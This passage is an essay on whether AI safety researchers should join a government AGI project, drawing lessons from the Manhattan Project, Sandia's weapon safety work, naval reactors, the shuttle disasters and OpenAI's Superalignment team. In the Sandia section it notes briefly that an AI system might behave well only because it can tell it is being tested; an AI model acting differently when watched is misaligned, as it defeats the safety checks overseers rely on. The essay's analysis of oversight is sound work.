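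Even a role with no influence might be worth filling. In the discussion of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Derek Shiller argued that a safety researcher in a ceremonial role could watch what the company was doing and keep its other researchers in daily contact with someone who was worried. The safety researcher could also record objections, report reckless behaviour, and be in place if the company's politics changed. The post's author replied that this depended on whether insiders would actually expose bad practices, and asked when they would do so if not now.

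The reply is fair, but not all the benefits Shiller describes depend on public exposure. For example, a written objection might help a later investigation, if the project lasted long enough to be investigated. Someone in a ceremonial role should still worry more about legitimizing the project than a colleague with real power, because their work does less good to offset it.

### Whether an elected government needs their approval

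An elected government has some legitimacy of its own, because voters can remove its leaders. If Congress openly debated and funded an AGI project, a safety researcher who joined would be serving a public decision rather than lending respectability to a chief executive's private plan. Some people who would refuse to work for a company might reasonably join such a project.

An election gives a government the right to make decisions, but it doesn't make the government's AI systems safe. Officials would still look to respected researchers for reassurance about safety. Democratic approval could therefore settle who should be in charge while barely weakening the argument that researchers who join make the project look safer. That approval would also come from only one country's voters, though an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger people everywhere.

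It is also unclear how much public support a project should need. Several employees of AI companies signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Carlsmith supports the right kind of global ban, but hadn't signed the statement when he answered a question about it in the discussion of his move. He was unsure what kind of public support to require for otherwise safe technology, particularly if the requirement went beyond ordinary democratic decision-making. A secret project wouldn't meet even the ordinary standard, because voters and most of their representatives couldn't approve something they didn't know about.

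### Serving in secret

If the project were secret, the public would know much less about who had joined, but the few officials deciding whether to continue it would still know who was on the safety team. A famous name on a safety report might reassure these officials more than it would the public, because they would have few other experts to ask. A dissenting researcher could correct any undue confidence by telling them clearly what the report didn't establish.

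Possible recruits might also find out who had joined. The researchers who could do this work are a small community, and they would notice if several well-known colleagues left their jobs without saying where they were going. They might assume that those colleagues had examined the project and approved of it. Security rules would prevent the colleagues from explaining their doubts, so nobody could correct this misleading impression among the people most likely to follow them.

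Researchers who join a secret project could also lend it legitimacy years later, if the government revealed it and named the respected people who had worked on its safety. Those researchers would then have to decide whether to defend decisions they had opposed inside the project, and the records that could prove their opposition might still be classified.

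## What scientists inside the Manhattan Project could influence

Both sides of the debate about joining cite the Manhattan Project. Supporters can point out that physicists inside it noticed a possible danger to the whole planet and investigated it. Opponents can reply that the government ignored other scientists in the project who asked it not to bomb a city without warning. Scientists had much more influence over deciding whether the bomb was safe to test than over how the government used it.

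### Starting the project

Some scientists had their greatest influence before there was much of a project to join. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, drafted the letter about atomic weapons that Albert Einstein signed for President Roosevelt in 1939. At first, the letter led to a badly run committee with little money. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how the physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to ask why the Americans hadn't responded to a British report on the bomb. The committee's head had filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence then pressed for a much larger effort, and the United States spent over 100 times as much in the next three years as in the previous three.

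German physicists had promising reactor results three months before the Americans did, but never used them to argue for a much bigger programme and never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. This comparison suggests that eager scientists can strongly influence whether a state project grows into a major effort.

The American and British scientists mostly wanted to get the bomb before Hitler. But Germany had given up its bomb programme in 1942, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Ord still considers the race reasonable given what people knew at the time, though he notes that signs of American work slightly sped up the German programme. Someone who urges Washington to start an AGI project because China might get there first risks misjudging the rival in a similar way.

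### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In July 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, met a small group of physicists at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) names eight others who were there, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. The group was considering a hydrogen bomb, in which heat from an atomic explosion would make light nuclei fuse. Teller noticed that the same heat might also fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If each reaction released enough energy to cause more, fusion could spread around the world.

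Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, about Teller's calculation that a runaway reaction was possible. Bethe "didn't believe it from the first minute", he recalled in an interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023), and he found unjustified assumptions in the calculation. Further work soon persuaded Teller and the others that such a reaction was impossible.

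Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in full in a 1946 report. A region of very hot air gains energy when its nitrogen nuclei fuse, and it loses energy when its electrons give off radiation, most of which escapes. The reaction can spread only if the gains are larger than the losses. The atmosphere is therefore safe as long as this ratio stays above 1:

Safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

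Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. Their most pessimistic calculation assumed the highest plausible reaction rate at every temperature and a high energy yield from every reaction. Even then, the air would lose more energy than the reactions produced. The safety factor fell as the air got hotter, which they found disquieting, but heating enough air to the most worrying temperatures would have taken a far bigger bomb than anyone was then planning. In a large hot region, escaping light would also carry off extra energy by colliding with electrons. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data.

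The three-in-a-million limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang attribute to Compton, comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. Buck wrote, as quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been higher than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that after another article revived the story in 1975, Bethe responded that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition. The physicists had compared two rates of energy flow, which doesn't produce a probability. People who cite Compton's limit as a model for AI may be relying on a rule that nobody applied.

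### Who could check the calculation

Ord gives the physicists credit for investigating the danger, since other teams might have dismissed it. But wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, so a calculation about the survival of humanity got less scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The people checking it also wanted the bomb to work. He thinks an independent team should have analysed the problem, and that a "red team" should have looked for the best arguments against going ahead.

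His evidence that able physicists could have made a serious mistake is the Castle Bravo test of 1954. The Los Alamos scientists expected an explosion of 5 megatons and got three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. The comparison is imperfect because the Bravo team was trying to predict the size of an explosion, whereas the ignition calculation made generous allowances for what nobody knew. But such allowances protect only against dangers somebody has thought of, and the Bravo team had overlooked a reaction.

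Outsiders could join the discussion only after the war. Before an underwater test in 1946, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman, who admitted he knew little nuclear physics, asked whether the explosion might ignite the sea. In a letter quoted by the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, he called the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe "exceedingly weak". Bethe (1946) answered such concerns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which project scientists had founded, and reassured a Senate committee. The government kept the full report classified until 1973.

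The episode supports joining in one way, because only somebody working on the bomb was likely to notice the danger. But Teller noticed it while trying to design a bigger weapon, so the episode is weaker evidence for having specialist safety staff. And because the calculations were reassuring, Compton never had to ask the army to give up the bomb, so nobody knows what the generals would have done if the physicists had told them there was a 1% chance of destroying the world.

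### The Franck Report

Scientists had much less say over the bomb's use. By the spring of 1945 Germany was defeated, and some members of the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago wanted to stop the government from using the bomb on Japan without warning. On 1 June, the Interim Committee, which advised the secretary of war, recommended using it without warning. A committee of seven led by the physicist James Franck wrote a reply within ten days.

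In *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues argued mainly from the long-term interests of the United States. They thought that only an international agreement could prevent a nuclear arms race, and that few countries would trust a nation that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly released it. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and the American public.

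The Franck Report also argued that if an agreement was hopeless, the United States should delay the first explosion to build up its lead, because an arms race was then inevitable and would begin with that explosion. The report estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test.

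The government sought a second scientific opinion from a panel of Oppenheimer, Compton, Lawrence and Enrico Fermi, which linked the laboratories to the Interim Committee. The panel gave the opposite advice, writing on 16 June that it could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). The *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) did recommend telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. Military censors later inked over parts of Franck's report, including a whole sentence after the explanation that scientists had built the bomb out of fear of Germany.

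Officials therefore did listen to scientists, but to four very senior ones who agreed with the policy. A safety researcher who reached a similar position in an AGI project could be very influential, but might also give officials a respectable reason to reject warnings from more junior colleagues.

### Szilard's petition and the Chicago poll

Szilard tried to reach the president directly with a petition. An early draft opposed using the bomb at all. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities himself before deciding. The petition is dated 17 July 1945, the day after the first test, and has 70 signatures, including Szilard's. Only one other member of Franck's committee,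 J. J. Nickson, signed it.

Secrecy limited how many people signed the petition. Many employees didn't know they were helping to build a bomb, so they couldn't object to its use. At Oak Ridge, which produced enriched uranium, the petition was popular until military authorities stopped it on the grounds that it implied a usable weapon existed. Teller was going to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of having listened.

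General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves, who held it until August. An assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. Many of the signers later failed to get the security clearance they needed for weapons work. Two undated lists in the same archive file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and the historian Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, thinks officials used the lists to retaliate.

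Compton also arranged a secret ballot at the Chicago laboratory in July. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled.

| Option | Votes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring a prompt surrender at the lowest cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
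| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but don't use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Altogether, 72% wanted some kind of demonstration followed by full use if Japan didn't surrender, and only 13% opposed all military use. But the most popular option, a "military demonstration", was ambiguous. Some voters may have imagined an explosion over an empty area, while an official could have taken it to mean bombing one city and then waiting. Daniels sent the results to Compton, who had already joined the other panel members in advising direct use. The United States gave no separate demonstration before bombing Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

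Even a clear poll might not have changed the decision, since the Interim Committee had made its recommendation six weeks earlier. The scientists had spent the war solving technical problems, and most began to organise only when the bomb was nearly ready. A researcher who wanted a say in how the government used AGI would have to ask for it long before the system worked.

### Why Joseph Rotblat left and others stayed

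Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944 because he feared a German bomb. That March, he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year he learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, American intelligence officers had found the evidence in Strasbourg, and James Chadwick, the head of the British team, probably told him. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

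Security officers had compiled a thick file accusing Joseph Rotblat of planning to take atomic secrets to the Soviets. He could disprove much of it, and their chief conceded the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his departure couldn't prompt anyone else to reconsider staying.

In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat explains why he thought other scientists stayed. Those who shared his concerns most often said they were curious whether the theory would work and wanted to put off debating the bomb's use until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. But he thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use the bomb. The physicist Richard Feynman later said,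 with some regret, that in the rush to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

Rotblat published this explanation 40 years later. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Brown (2025) considers his departure "no less noble" but far more complicated than he made it sound. Even so, he seems to have been the only scientist who left for this reason, although many had joined mainly out of fear of Germany. That should worry anyone who plans to join an AGI project and leave if its purpose changes. A recruit who joined to keep ahead of China could likewise stay after learning that China wasn't racing.

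### Influence after the war

Hiroshima made the scientists famous, and in early September 1945, 17 of them said they were horrified by how the government had used their discovery. *Scientists Horrified*, a newspaper report from the time, identifies their spokesman, Samuel Allison, as one of the people who had directed the first test. The scientists were taking a risk, because the army had told Szilard in a letter that the limits on what project staff could reveal still applied after Japan's surrender.

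The scientists had their clearest success in the debate over who would control atomic energy in peacetime. A bill that the War Department supported in October 1945 would have let serving officers hold senior posts and set severe penalties for security breaches. Scientists from the project's laboratories formed a federation, lobbied Congress and explained the issue to journalists and civic groups. Many backed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. Truman signed an amended version, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946, and a commission of five civilians took over from the army the following January.

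The scientists' standing as insiders probably helped. Senators were willing to hear Szilard testify that the United States would be at a disadvantage in an arms race. He estimated that the country would need ten years and $20 billion a year to spread out its cities and industries, while the Soviet Union could do so in two or three years, according to the press report *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. He also blamed the project's internal secrecy for an 18-month delay, which an outsider could hardly have done.

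But being insiders had done the same people little good in June 1945. By autumn, the public knew about the bomb, Congress had to pass a law, and scientists who disliked the army's plans could go back to universities. Many politicians also had their own reasons for preferring civilian control. The scientists' standing as insiders seems to have helped only when combined with these conditions, and an AGI project that stayed secret after it succeeded would remove most of them.

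The victory was also limited. The Act gave the armed forces a formal liaison committee and kept nuclear information strictly secret, and the commission went on building bombs. Negotiations over international control, which Franck's committee had cared about most, failed. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) summarises a study of those years by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe. They find that technical experts may play a critical role but "need to be politically savvy", and that public opinion can favour cooperation but is easy to manipulate.

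Scientists could also gain standing without staying to the end. Rotblat, who left the project early, helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Einstein, who never worked on the project, was the most famous scientist in the debate. Someone who already has a reputation in AI safety may not need to join a state project to be heard later.

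### How well the comparison fits AI

The physicists could put a limit on the danger of ignition, even without some of the measurements, because they understood how hot gases lose energy. Safety work on AI is harder because no comparable calculation shows whether a superintelligence would follow its developers' intentions. In the discussion of *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb*, one reader points out that people building AGI understand their technology less well and are therefore more likely to make a mistake with it. A safety team might have to tell officials that its tests had found nothing wrong but that it couldn't say how much this proved, and officials in a hurry could easily ignore that warning.

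Another difference is who uses the technology. The scientists built the bomb, and the president and the armed forces decided whether to drop it. An AI company builds a model, uses it internally and decides whether to release it. Gibbons compares the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with a chief executive's power to release a model, and thinks the analogy is a useful warning against giving one person so much responsibility. But harm from a released model comes later, when other people misuse it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Safety staff at an AI company can therefore affect how people use a model by testing it and building safeguards before release. If the state took over, officials would make more of these decisions, and the researchers' position would become more like that of the Chicago scientists.

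AI also began in companies and universities, during peacetime and largely in public. Thousands of people outside any future project already understand the technology, whereas in 1945 almost nobody outside the Manhattan Project and its British partner knew enough to question the experts. AI researchers also have other possible employers and have had years to debate the risks publicly. These differences give them more bargaining power than Szilard had, provided they use it before the work becomes secret.

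Ord treats the bomb as one case similar to AI and warns against relying on it too heavily. His list of people who changed the project's course is also biased towards those who turned out to matter. The history shows that a government can take a technical warning seriously and still ignore its scientists' advice about using the bomb, but a recruit can't infer from it how likely either outcome is. Much also depended on particular people. If Oppenheimer had encouraged Teller to circulate the petition at Los Alamos, it might have had many more signatures, though it would still have had to go through Groves.

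## How safety specialists fared in later state programmes

The Manhattan Project's scientists came to build a bomb and took up questions of safety and policy as they arose. Later American programmes employed engineers for decades to keep dangerous machines from failing. Official inquiries have closely examined three of these programmes: nuclear weapons, the navy's reactors and the space shuttle. All three had formal safety policies, but they gave these engineers very different amounts of power.

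### Sandia and the unsafe bombs

Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico designs the electrical systems that arm American nuclear weapons. Until the late 1960s, these designs didn't fully allow for fires and crashes. The weapons had at least 31 serious accidents between 1950 and 1968, including these three:

- In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. According to the physicist Sidney Drell, a single switch kept one of them from exploding at full power.
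- In 1966 two aircraft collided over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two bombs went off and contaminated a village with plutonium.
- In 1968 a bomber crashed near an American base at Thule in Greenland, and the explosives in all four of its bombs went off. Officials could have mistaken a nuclear explosion there for the start of a war.

None of the 31 accidents caused a nuclear explosion, but that is too few accidents to show that the risk was low. If each had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would have been about a 5% chance that none occurred. Two months after the Thule crash, the military set a limit of one in a million on the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident.

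By 1972 Sandia had designed a safety system, which the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) describes. Two switches called strong links block the firing circuit. One closes only when it receives a code from the operator, and the other only when it detects the motion of a weapon in flight. A weak link beside them breaks in a fire, so the weapon can no longer arm. Sandia also recommended a conventional explosive that rarely goes off in a crash. It has about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the standard explosive, so a warhead of the same power is heavier.

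Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973 and required the new electrical system in every new design. He also wanted to fix the weapons already in service. In late 1974 his superior, Glenn Fowler, wrote to Major General Ernest Graves at the Atomic Energy Commission, recommending that the government refit or retire many of them. Peurifoy said the letter caused "fireworks" in Washington because officials could no longer claim that nobody had told them. Sandia later reprinted it in its *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*.

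Some of Sandia's managers opposed a refit. They argued that it would imply the laboratory had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. The armed forces cared more about having weapons ready to use, and new weapons took priority in the budget for improving the stockpile. Peurifoy and his colleague Bill Stevens refused to approve new weapons without the safety system. They had no veto over weapons the military already held, so they had to persuade people to refit them. Another colleague, Stan Spray, showed officials circuit boards that his team had burned in tests. Sandia gave these briefings to over 5,000 people between 1975 and 1990.

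A presidential task group complained in 1985 that the government had known since 1973 how to make the weapons safer but had started modifying them only in 1984. Another review warned in 1988 that attention to safety had waned. The Energy Department's top weapons official was responsible for safety, but the post had no permanent holder for more than three years before October 1990.

Peurifoy finally made progress in 1989, when Senator John Glenn visited Sandia and heard a 30-minute briefing. Glenn took the matter to the energy secretary, who raised it with Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. Peurifoy also became a key source for articles in *The Washington Post*. In June 1990, more than 15 years after Fowler's letter, Cheney temporarily removed one of the most worrying weapons, the SRAM-A missile, from bombers on alert. In a tribute to Peurifoy, Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019) asks whether the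 government would respond any better to a major new safety problem.

### What the Drell panel changed

Congress asked Drell and two other physicists to investigate, and they reported in December 1990. They praised the military's care in handling weapons but found a conflict of interest in the safety review system. An officer from the service that would use a weapon always chaired the group that reviewed it, and most members usually reported to that service too, so officers who delayed a weapon could harm their own careers.

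The panel wanted designers to prove that a weapon was safe, rather than rely on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous. It recommended a "red team" to look for faults in each weapon. The team would exclude anyone who had helped develop the weapon, and it could take unresolved disputes to the secretaries of defense and energy. A separate advisory committee would report to both secretaries.

The panel recommended putting the new electrical system in every weapon, and the safer explosive and a fire-resistant core in every bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* later found that the government had mostly resolved the panel's concerns, partly by retiring weapons. The end of the Cold War probably helped, because the armed forces needed fewer weapons.

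Peurifoy's career is a strong argument for joining a state programme. Spray thought nothing would have happened without him, and an outsider couldn't have done the tests or blocked the new designs. But Peurifoy told the journalist Eric Schlosser that he regretted not having been braver, and he received a poor performance rating the year he briefed Glenn. His efforts also took over 15 years, whereas Aschenbrenner forecasts that an AGI project would get from its start to superintelligence in about three.

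### Why one navy office could run reactors safely

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the navy's reactor programme in 1948 and directed it for 34 years. The programme has run 273 reactors for a total of more than 7,700 years, according to DVIDS's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) reports that the programme's ships have safely travelled over 179 million miles. The programme had never had a reactor accident when NASA (2003) studied it. These figures come from the programme itself and describe only its reactors. The navy lost two nuclear-powered submarines, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968. Two months after losing the *Thresher*, it started SUBSAFE, a separate programme to prevent flooding.

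Many people could stop a reactor test. The group overseeing the test had a representative from each of the shipyard, the crew, the design laboratory and the reactor office, and its decisions had to be unanimous. Anyone the group assigned to watch the reactor could halt an operation that looked unsafe. Before a new reactor started up, a team from headquarters examined the crew, and the director had to give permission personally.

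Important engineering decisions also needed the agreement of every technical section involved. Disputes went to the director, and when nobody disagreed, managers had to look for objections. Heads of field offices and contractors spoke privately with the director at least every two weeks, so a worried engineer's message only had to pass through a few managers.

The office had no separate safety department. NASA's investigators concluded that it didn't need one, because safety was part of every engineer's job. However, one senior official coordinated reactor safety and had no responsibility for schedules or budgets. Someone wanting to make this kind of organisation safer would do better to run one of its engineering sections than to ask for a safety title.

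It seems odd that this worked, because the same office was responsible for both the reactors and their safety. Official accounts describe the arrangement differently. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) praises the navy for separating technical authority from programme management. NASA's study, published a month earlier, found that the reactor office combined the two and in that respect resembled the shuttle programme more than SUBSAFE.

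Both descriptions could be right. The reactor office controlled its own projects but was independent of the fleet that wanted to use the ships. The fleet ran the reactors day to day within limits the office set. An AGI project might copy this by giving one technical office control over both development and safety, while keeping it separate from the officials who wanted to deploy the AI. But that office could still race if its own leaders wanted to finish first.

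Several other conditions protected the reactor office from pressure to hurry:

- Its director serves for eight years, longer than a president can be sure of staying in office, and has direct access to the energy and navy secretaries, according to a briefing by Naval Reactors.
- The main contractors received a fixed fee on top of their costs, with no bonuses that might reward them for cutting corners.
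- Engineers expected to remain responsible for a design throughout their careers, so a quick fix could become their own problem later.
- The reactors had large safety margins and usually gave operators time to respond, whereas a fault on the shuttle could lead to disaster much faster.

Outsiders saw little of the evidence. Most of the technical requirements were secret, and independent review of reactor safety came mainly from the civilian nuclear regulator and its advisers, who examined new designs. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2003) praised the office's commitment to protecting the public after receiving reports on its waste, workplace safety and radiation exposure, but those reports wouldn't have let the board check a reactor's design. The record shows that a secretive programme can be safe, but secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to notice if standards fell under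 a worse director.

### The warning before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They feared the rubber seals in the boosters' joints would fail in the cold. The company first advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F (12°C), but its managers then changed their minds. *40 years after Challenger*, from The Public's Radio, reports that one of the engineers, Bob Ebeling, was frantic in the car the next day and said everyone would die. *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board.

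The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the written advice against launching or that the engineers still objected. The commission thought these officials would almost certainly have cancelled the launch if they had known all the facts. The engineers could advise against the launch but couldn't stop it, and their managers could overrule them without telling those officials.

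NASA's safety staff had even less influence. Nobody invited them to the discussion with Thiokol, and none of them sat on the team that made key decisions during the countdown. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across NASA, had 20 staff. One spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the space shuttle's boosters, the head of reliability reported to the official in charge of developing the hardware. Marshall also lost safety staff as flights increased, partly because NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" and expected it to need less checking.

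Marshall's records already contained evidence of the danger. Engineers had found only one problem with the seals in the boosters' main joints during the first nine flights, but more than half the missions from the tenth onwards had one. Marshall's head of reliability later admitted that the trend "jumps off the page" once someone assembles the data. After serious damage to a different booster joint in 1985, Marshall formally restricted the next six launches but didn't tell the managers above it, and the shuttle kept flying.

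An outside panel of experts also missed the problem. Congress had created it to advise NASA on safety after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. The panel studied many parts of the shuttle, but the commission found no sign that it had ever examined the design of the booster joints. Access to evidence doesn't help outsiders much if they have too much to check and don't know where to look.

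### Columbia and the call for an independent authority

The commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA and independence from its programmes. NASA created the office in July 1986, but didn't give it that authority. Most safety staff still got their funding from the programmes they were checking. Congress's auditors pointed this out in 1990, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same problem in 2003. In July 2002, another task force warned that nobody independent had the power to halt a critical part of a mission. It suggested giving a safety body one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch.

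Less than seven months later, *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. A team of engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers refused. The engineers then had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have provided the evidence. They relied on a computer model, but the foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for.

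Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years, and NASA's managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem rather than a safety risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) applies the idea to both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The same thing could easily happen in an AGI project whose models often behaved strangely in tests but hadn't yet caused a disaster.

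NASA was under pressure to finish the International Space Station without delay. It had also cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, according to the journalist Graham Warwick. The shuttle had 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and managers had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

The board recommended an independent technical authority with its own money from NASA headquarters and no responsibility for schedules or costs. The authority would:

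- set the technical standards and be the only body that could waive them;
- decide what counted as an abnormal event;
- verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch.

The board found support for this in the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks the US Air Force's rockets before launch. The rockets it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The rockets and customers may have differed in other ways, so independent checking might explain only part of the gap.

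NASA's study of the navy found that this approach has a drawback, because each extra person with a veto makes the project manager less powerful and therefore less accountable if something goes wrong. In an AGI project, managers might stop looking for dangers themselves because they expect the safety team to find them.

### What gave the engineers influence

The table compares the three programmes in the periods that the inquiries examined.

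| | Nuclear weapons | Naval reactors | Space shuttle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could stop work? | Sandia's engineers could block new designs but not withdraw old weapons | Staff watching a test could halt it, and the director had to approve each new reactor's start-up | Managers could; safety staff had no veto |
| Who paid and supervised safety staff? | A laboratory with no authority over the armed forces | The reactor office, whose director had direct access to the energy and navy secretaries | Mostly the programmes they checked |
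| How did schedules matter? | New weapons came before repairs to old ones | A long-serving director and fixed fees limited the pressure | Flight targets rose while safety staff or budgets fell |
| What could outsiders see? | Very little until insiders briefed a senator and the press | Little beyond reviews of new designs | More, but advisers missed the booster problem |

Whether a project needed the engineers' approval to go ahead seems to have mattered more than whether it had a separate safety office. The navy's reactor office did well without a separate safety department, while NASA had several safety offices that failed to prevent two disasters.

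Sandia offers the best evidence, because the same engineers made much the same case about old and new weapons. They could refuse to approve new designs, and the first bomb with their electrical system entered service in 1977, five years after they developed the system. They could only give advice about the old weapons, and some of those stayed on alert until 1990. Their power to refuse explains only part of the difference, because it is also cheaper to add a safety feature to a new design than to refit an old one. But a recruit to an AGI project should probably care more about which decisions need their approval than about the size of the safety team.

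It also mattered who had the burden of proof. The Drell panel and the Columbia board both thought a project should have to show it was safe. At NASA, worried engineers had to prove the danger, and their managers controlled some of the evidence they needed. A safety researcher on an AGI project would be in the same position if they had to prove a model was dangerous before getting the computing power to test it.

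The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* holds individuals responsible for what they did, but concludes that retirements, resignations and transfers alone couldn't solve NASA's problems. Recruiting better staff probably isn't enough either, unless some of them reach posts where they can change the rules.

A recruit can't infer from these three cases how often safety staff succeed. The *Challenger* and *Columbia* inquiries happened because people died, and the Columbia board chose the navy's programmes as examples because they had good records. Programmes with more ordinary results attracted less attention, and some may still be secret.

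The engineers also understood their machines much better than AI researchers understand theirs. Sandia engineer Jason Weaver explains that the lab can claim a weapon has less than a one-in-a-million chance of exploding in an accident, without having to test a nuclear bomb, because the safety features rely on known physical principles. Spray could burn a circuit board and show a general what had happened to it, and the board would burn the same way outside a test. An AI system, however, might behave well only because it could tell that it was being tested. So even a safety researcher with Rickover's authority over an AGI project might not know when to use it.

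## What happened to safety teams inside frontier AI companies

Many of the people a government-run AGI project would want to hire already work on safety at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Unlike the history of bomb and shuttle programs, their experience involves the same technology the project would build. These companies have also made specific public promises about safety since 2023, and outsiders can check whether the companies kept some of them.

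### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI founded a Superalignment team and gave it four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that month.

This was less generous than it sounded, because it was a share of the 2023 total and the total was growing. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be only 1.25% of it by 2027. The team doesn't seem to have received even what was promised. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. According to *OpenAI exodus*, a blog post from that month, Leike said he left because he thought OpenAI had starved the team of resources, broken its promise about computing power and become increasingly hostile to safety work.

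OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was redistributing the work across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman replied that they didn't yet know when future models would be safe enough to release, and that it was fine if this caused delays. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman the previous November, and Altman had returned within days, so the team had probably lost its most powerful supporter six months before it closed.

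Within weeks Altman announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise on important decisions across the company's projects. He would lead it, as Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*. Altman left the committee that September, when OpenAI put it under independent board members and gave it the power to delay releases.

In October 2024 OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Its head, Miles Brundage, left partly because of limits on what he could publish. OpenAI had already moved Aleksander Mądry, who ran its work on catastrophic risks, to a different job. A former senior employee told a reporter that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power.

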